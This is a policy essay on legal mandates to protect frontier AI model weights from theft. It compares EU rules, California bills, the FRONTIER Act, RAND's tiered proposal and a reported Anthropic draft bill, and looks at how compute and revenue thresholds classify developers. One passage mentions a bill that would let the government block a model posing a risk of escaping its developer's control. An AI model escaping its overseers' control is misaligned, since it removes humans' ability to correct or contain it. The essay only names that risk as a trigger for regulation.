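A mandate can bind each holder of the weights directly, or it can make the developer answer for every copy. The EU mostly takes the second approach. If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository or supplies a copy for a customer's own infrastructure, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the parameters of an unreleased model, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. They must also protect those parameters in transport and storage and restrict physical access to the data centres. When a cloud company owns the data centre, the signatory presumably has to secure this by contract.

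Making the developer responsible has two advantages. The developer decides who receives the weights, and it will hand out fewer copies if it has to answer for all of them. The regulator also needs to deal with only a handful of firms. But a developer can't easily inspect a cloud company's staff or the software that separates one customer from another. A small lab has little power to demand changes from a supplier a hundred times its size. If the lab goes bankrupt after a theft, there may be nobody left to hold responsible.

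Binding holders directly puts the duty on whoever controls the building and the machines. An inspector can check a cloud company once for all its customers. However, the company may not know that a particular set of files contains a covered model, and after a theft the company and its customer could blame each other. The cost would also fall heavily on evaluators. A non-profit with thirty employees couldn't build SL4 storage, so a strict duty might end independent testing of the weights.

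The two approaches, regulating the developer and regulating the holder, work better together. The developer would keep a register of all copies and could transfer covered weights only to a holder that meets the standard. The holder would have its own security duty from the day the developer told it in writing what the files were. EU data protection law already divides responsibility in roughly this way, imposing security duties on both the company that decides how to use personal data and the suppliers that process it. Evaluators could do most of their work at the developer's premises, which the large labs already accept for embedded evaluators.

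SB 53 would need a change to fit this arrangement. It does not count lending a model to evaluators as deployment, so those weights presumably stay "unreleased" and within the developer's security plan. But supplying a private copy to a bank does count as deployment, so the developer could argue that its plan no longer has to cover the weights, even though a copy is now in a building it doesn't control.

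### Firms that fine-tune someone else's model

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its private copy of the large lab's flagship model, which took 3×10^26 operations to train. Existing laws and bills differ widely on how much new training would make the bank responsible for the modified model.

| Rule | New training compute that makes the bank responsible |
|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill | Any amount |
| EU, if the bank can't find out the original compute | More than 3.3×10^24 |
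| SB 1047 | 3×10^25, if it costs over $10 million |
| EU, if the bank knows the original compute | More than 10^26 |
| SB 53 | Apparently about 10^26 of the bank's own |

The EU's two figures both come from its one-third rule. If a firm can neither learn nor estimate the original training compute, and the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold rather than a third of the original compute. A bank that doesn't know how much compute the lab used becomes responsible at one-thirtieth of the compute that would make a bank that does know responsible, even if they make identical changes. A lab that keeps its training compute secret, as most do, passes part of the burden to its customers.

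The European Commission set the threshold at a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model's risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. It accepts that few modifications are that large today. The threshold makes sense for deciding who should evaluate a modified model, but it has little to do with theft. The bank's copy was worth stealing before the bank changed it, and it is still worth stealing after a week of fine-tuning.

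If the duty applies to anyone who holds the weights, the bank must protect its copy from the day it arrives, and nobody needs to measure the fine-tuning. A minimum for new compute is needed only for firms that start from published weights, and a tenth of the original compute, as suggested earlier, still seems reasonable.

Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never receive the weights. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made such a modification. A security mandate should treat it as the deciding factor, so the developer would protect the customer's version along with its own.

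### When coverage should end

A model withdrawn from sale still needs protection, because a thief can run a retired model as easily as a current one. Under the EU's Code, a developer that keeps its weights private can end the security duty only by securely deleting them. To do that, it has to find every backup and any copies, including fine-tuned versions, held by hosts, evaluators and customers. The register of copies would make it possible to check this.

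Many labs would rather keep old models for research, which need not cost much. An archived model doesn't have to serve customers, so the lab can store it on drives with no network connection. That is far cheaper than protecting a model running on thousands of chips.

A mandate can also stop covering a model that turns out to be harmless, or that a published model has overtaken. The EU's procedure for accepted rebuttals is a useful precedent. The provider's duties end when the Commission notifies the provider that it has accepted the argument, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. For weights, a relevant change might be a new technique that draws a dangerous ability out of an old model. Reinstating the duty then helps only if nobody has already copied the weights, so a model that is no longer covered should keep ordinary commercial security.

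New laws also have to deal with models that already exist. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. That is a long time to leave weights unprotected, but this delay probably does little harm because open models have almost certainly already overtaken nearly all of these models.

A bankrupt lab's weights may be its most valuable asset, and its creditors will want to sell them. The duty to secure them should therefore pass to the administrator and then to the buyer, even if neither has trained a model.

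### The start-up and the cloud company

The start-up's first run uses 2×10^26 operations. If the start-up trains at a steady rate for 100 days and releases the model two months later, the date its obligations begin depends on the wording as follows.

| Wording | When the start-up's duty begins |
|---|---|
| Release or sale | About day 160 |
| Compute used so far exceeds 10^26 | Day 50 |
| Training begun with the intention to exceed 10^26 (SB 53) | Day 1, but with no security plan required |
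| Before training begins (SB 1047) | Before day 1 |
| Known that the model will exceed 10^25 (EU notice) | When it commits the chips |

SB 53 does not require the start-up to have a security plan, because it has no revenue. SB 1047 would have covered the training run, which costs well over the bill's $100 million minimum. Even so, a start-up that learned of its security duty when it committed the chips to the run would have no time to build SL4 storage.

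None of the four laws and bills would require a cloud company to guard the weights of the large lab's flagship model just because it stores them. SB 1047's customer checks might not have applied either, because storing a model takes very little computing. If the duty followed possession, the company's obligations would depend on whether it can read the weights. If the lab encrypts the files and keeps the key elsewhere, a thief who breaks into the cloud company gets nothing useful, and ordinary security is enough. Once the company runs the model on its chips, the weights have to be there in usable form, and the company should have to meet the same standard as the lab.

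A cloud company that built an SL4 cluster to keep the large lab's business could also rent space in it to the start-up. The start-up could then begin its first run without waiting 18 months for its own building.

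## Combining triggers into tiers and keeping them current

Every trigger examined so far misclassifies at least one of the six invented developers. Most recent American bills therefore combine two or more triggers, usually a compute threshold and a financial one. How a bill combines them affects which developers it covers as much as the thresholds themselves do.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

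Suppose there are 225 models, each from a different firm, and only 25 are worth guarding. A regulator has two tests. Each test alone misses 20 per cent of the models worth guarding and wrongly covers 20 per cent of the others. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the regulator gets these results:

| Rule | Worth guarding but missed | Harmless but covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 5 | 40 |
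| Both tests ("and") | 9 | 8 |
| Either test ("or") | 1 | 72 |

The "and" rule catches only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the models worth guarding. The "or" rule misses only the 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent that both tests miss. If security costs each firm $200 million a year, firms waste $14.4 billion a year on harmless models under the "or" rule and $1.6 billion under the "and" rule, but the "and" rule leaves nine valuable models unguarded.

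In practice, different tests' errors are rarely independent. A lab that trains efficiently will probably fall below a 10^26 compute threshold and also have little revenue, so adding "or $500 million of revenue" doesn't catch it. Joining tests with "or" helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. For example, better algorithms can bring a dangerous model below a compute threshold, but they don't lower its score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

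A regulator can also use the tests in sequence, starting with a wide, cheap screen. Any model the screen catches must take a capability test, and the expensive duty applies only if that test doesn't clear the model. This is still an "and" rule, since a model must meet both conditions. But the legislature can set the screen very wide, because a firm caught by mistake pays only for an evaluation, not for a new data centre.

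Suppose the screen flags 24 of the 25 valuable models and 100 of the 200 harmless ones. The test then misses two of the 24 and wrongly covers five of the 100. In total, three valuable models go unguarded and five harmless ones are covered, both fewer than under the "and" rule. Testing all 124 flagged models would cost at most $31 million, based on the earlier estimate of up to $250,000 per test.

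Those error rates are hypothetical, and a poor test would make more errors. A model that the screen misses never gets tested, so the regulator also needs the power to designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

### How the chemical-plant rules did it

The United States has already run a security regime of this kind, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007. Any site holding more than a listed amount of certain chemicals had to fill in an online questionnaire, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to identify high-risk sites and sort them into four tiers. Roughly 40,000 sites filed, and DHS placed about 3,300 of them, or one in twelve, in a tier. The other sites had to do little beyond filing the questionnaire.

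CFATS is one of the seven regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied for RAND. They describe DHS auditors working with each high-risk site on its own security plan, and accepting alternative measures where a site couldn't meet a requirement directly. This takes a lot of staff, and in 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that DHS might need another seven to nine years to review the plans. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer firms.

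The screen also depended on sites reporting themselves. In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The depot held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but its owner had never filed the questionnaire. Cloud companies' records would make a compute screen somewhat easier to check.

DHS could mostly leave the CFATS list of chemical amounts alone, because a tonne of chlorine is as dangerous today as it was in 2007. An AI mandate won't be able to do the same with compute thresholds, since a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year.

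Other regimes in the RAND study also base their tiers on consequences. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, sorts them into low, moderate and high impact according to how much harm a breach could do. The government also classifies secrets by potential harm, and neither system sorts by the size of the supplier.

### RAND's three tiers

SAFE-AI, the study's own proposal, is the only one of the four designs here built specifically for security. It is a hypothetical regime that Congress would have to create, and it uses training compute as a proxy for consequence.

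| Tier | Training compute | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 10^26 | Baseline controls and protection against state attackers; regular audits, government break-in tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | Baseline controls; yearly audits |
| 3 | Below 10^23 | Baseline controls; registration and self-certification |

The baseline controls would be roughly SL3. For Tier 1, Mitch and colleagues add standards intended to reach SL3 to SL4. These specify a result, such as preventing a state's hackers from copying the weights, and leave the method to the lab. The thresholds are illustrative, and a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the real ones.

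Tiers make classification mistakes less serious. A lab that finishes just below 10^26 still has to meet SL3, and securing a harmless model in Tier 2 costs its developer much less than meeting SL4 would. But compute alone determines which developers must be able to stop attacks by a state, which is the most expensive requirement. Tier 1 would include the large lab, the start-up and the open-weight lab. The efficient lab and the large company would be in Tier 2. The biology group would be outside the regime because SAFE-AI covers only general-purpose models.

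The bottom tier, Tier 3, has no lower limit. This seems to be a drafting slip, since Mitch and colleagues say the law would apply to "select" labs with high-risk models. A student who trained a tiny language model for a class would have to register it and meet something like SL3. A minimum compute threshold would fix this.

The proposed fines also favour firms with little revenue. To protect small firms, the study suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. The efficient lab could then be fined at most $1.6 million and the start-up could not be fined at all, while compliance might cost $200 million a year. The regulator could still suspend their training, but a cap based on research spending would work better.

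### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It was a 269-page discussion draft, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft would have covered only developers that trained a model above 10^26 operations and also had more than $50 million in gross revenue. Only large developers would have had to publish a framework covering the security of their weights. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. The draft applied one to every developer, so the start-up would have had no obligations, not even to report the theft of its weights. A forum essay, *Congress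 moves at tech pace*, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a revised bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which has three tiers.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents |
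| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The forum essay puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

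The bill removes the revenue floor from the lowest tier. Contrary to the essay, this closes the loophole only for transparency and incident reports. Only large developers need a security framework, and a developer counts as large only if it meets the revenue test as well as the spending test. The start-up would therefore have to report a theft of its weights but would not need a plan to prevent one. Removing the revenue condition from the middle tier would solve this.

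For the firms it covers, the bill goes further than the state laws. It protects "nonpublic" weights, whereas the state laws protect "unreleased" ones, so a closed model stays covered after it goes on sale. Unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every part of the framework, including weight security. The bill doesn't specify a security level, so the minimum could be anything from SL2 to SL4.

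Its spending test counts money whether or not the firm spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. The threshold of $1 billion over 36 months is lower than it looks, because it averages about $333 million a year. The large company, at $300 million a year, would fall just short. Oddly, security spending also counts, so a firm near the threshold could cross it by spending more to protect its model.

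The bill was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action beyond its referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's draft and the start-up objection

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

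That framework, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), covers a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The invented start-up is covered despite having no revenue, because the second condition can be met through either revenue or research spending, and it spends $1.2 billion on research. The efficient lab is excluded because a developer must meet both conditions, and the lab has too little revenue and research spending to meet the second. Whether the large company is covered depends on how much of its $50 billion counts as AI-derived.

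The day after Politico's report, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would hurt start-ups. In the post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, he conceded that some of the ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies". He would be right about start-ups if the bill used compute alone, because a training run of that size costs about $3 million today, and many start-ups can raise that much.

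The money condition in the June framework resolves most of this objection, if the bill keeps it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, had already said of the revenue test, in comments to WIRED, that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". A start-up could more easily meet the spending test, but one that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford some security.

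Sacks's wider warning that the bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley is harder to dismiss. As software companies add AI to their products, more of their sales could count as AI-derived revenue. Any company with more than $500 million of such revenue would then come under the bill if it trained a single $3 million model. These companies aren't start-ups, but most wouldn't be at the frontier. The bill would cover fewer of them if it counted only revenue from models the firm trained itself.

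According to Bot Mutiny, the leaked bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Theft is not the bill's main subject. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company then said it would rewrite part of the bill.

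The June framework also says a capability threshold may eventually make sense, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Kaplan's disclosure in December suggests that it already does, since some of the company's leading models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

A fourth federal text may rely on capability from the start. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in September that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not published the text by then, and Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put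 their agreement on hold.

### Four rules applied to the six developers

The table compares four simple rules. The last one starts with a broad screen, at 10^25 for general models and 10^23 for biology models, and then applies a danger test based on how much a thief would gain over what anyone can download. The table assumes that the start-up's model beats the open-weight lab's published one in at least one dangerous field, and that the large lab spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

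| Developer | 10^26 and $500m revenue | 10^25 alone | $1bn a year on AI research | Screen, then test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Flagship only (wrong) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Missed (wrong) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient lab | Not covered | Covered (wrong) | Not covered | Tested and cleared |
| Large company | Not covered | Covered (wrong) | Not covered | Tested and cleared |
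| Open-weight lab, next model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Biology group, if its model is dangerous | Missed (wrong) | Missed (wrong) | Missed (wrong) | Covered |

The first rule, which resembles California's, requires both a minimum revenue and 10^26 operations. It therefore misses the start-up, which has too little revenue, and the large lab's smaller model, which uses too few operations.

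The 10^25 rule, by contrast, covers too much. It requires the large company to guard an unremarkable model and the efficient lab to guard one that is worse than models anyone can download. It still misses the biology group, whose model used only a tenth of the threshold compute.

The spending rule does surprisingly well, misclassifying only the biology group. Some of that is luck, since the efficient lab is harmless only because other developers have published better models. If they stopped publishing and the lab kept improving, the spending rule would still not cover it, whereas its next model would be tested under the screen. A spending rule also doesn't distinguish between a firm that spends $2 billion well and one that spends it badly.

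The two-stage rule gets all six right only if the test works. Evaluators could wrongly clear the biology group, since they know less about testing biology models. Most of the academic projects that the 10^23 screen catches should get only the short review by biologists suggested earlier. Because a model can't be tested until it exists, the large company would have to keep its weights at an interim level such as SL3 until the result came in.

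### Who can change a threshold

A threshold that suits today's models will soon be out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the threshold will be 36 times too high after two years. Lawmakers have four main ways to update it.

| Method | Who decides | How it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statute | The legislature | Nobody passes a new law |
| Yearly review (SB 53) | An agency recommends, the legislature decides | The legislature ignores the advice |
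| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission doesn't act, or either body objects |
| Agency rule | An agency, within limits set by statute | The agency waits, or a court blocks the rule |

Fixing the threshold in statute gives firms the most certainty. It also favors whoever wins the first debate over the number, because changing it later requires another legislative majority. The 10^26 figure has remained in use since 2023.

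Congress sometimes puts an expiry date in a law to force itself to review it. The main developer duties in the Great American AI Act would have lapsed after three years. But rules can expire without being updated. Congress let the legal authority for CFATS lapse in July 2023, and DHS could no longer make chemical plants follow their security plans.

California's yearly review gives legislators a recommendation, which they can ignore. The Department of Technology will also depend on the labs for information, because the labs keep most of their training compute secret. A lab that shares only favorable figures could influence the recommendation without lobbying.

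The FRONTIER Act could make that review largely pointless. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not clearly cover a state law that directly ordered firms to protect their weights, so a state security mandate might survive.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. On paper, this is the quickest of the public procedures. But the article's stated purpose for such changes is to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which can differ from the level of danger. Governments may also want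 to protect leading domestic companies. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the general models that their own companies were building.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute and money thresholds by rule, but not lower them. The bill directs the official to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the official found that models at 10^25 had become dangerous, the official could only decline to raise the threshold.

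At each review, held at least every two years, the covered firms can argue for a higher threshold, and opponents can at most delay the increase. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill as flexible because it licenses outside verifiers and doesn't write technical standards into law. That is a fair description of its approach to standards, but its scope is much less flexible.

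An agency can move fast when it doesn't have to consult anyone. The executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA and its partners 60 days to define a covered model. But a president can revoke an order, as happened to Biden's. Also, when the definition is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has influenced it.

### Legal limits in the United States

Congress may let an agency set a threshold if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide the decision. This test is easy to meet. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a regulator decide how much telecoms companies must pay into a subsidy fund. A statute that told an agency to cover models whose theft could cause catastrophic harm, within a stated range of compute, would very probably meet it.

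The agency's power has to be explicit, though. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they still respect a clear grant of power to define a term. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation for decisions of great economic importance. An agency that used a vague AI safety law to order SL4 across the industry would probably lose in court.

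Congress can't copy the European system of objections. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Both houses have to pass a resolution to overturn an agency's threshold, and then either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto.

Under one bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This avoids the problem and is lawful, but it's hardly easier than passing a new statute, because any senator who could block a bill could probably block the update too.

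Ordinary rulemaking is also slow, even if an agency has the power to lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires the agency to publish a proposed change and consider comments, which often takes a year or more, and then wait at least 180 days before the change takes effect. In 18 months, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency compounds to about 15-fold. A firm could delay the change further by suing.

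A legislature could reverse the default by having the statute lower the screen by a factor of three each year unless the agency published reasons not to. If the agency stalled, the screen would end up too wide instead of too narrow. Firms that wanted to avoid unnecessary tests would then have a reason to help the agency with its review. Starting from 10^25, the screen would reach about 10^24 after two years, and a run of that size would cost perhaps $150,000 at the prices expected by then. The reductions would need to stop around there, or evaluators would have to test thousands of harmless models.

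The second-stage test can stay current without rulemaking if it compares each model with the best openly released ones, because every new open release changes the comparison the day it appears. Since *Field v. Clark* (1892), American courts have accepted that a law's effect can depend on a fact an official must establish. Here, that fact would be whether a thief could download an equally dangerous model. The official would still have to run the comparison promptly, and a covered firm would have good reason to press for a lenient one.
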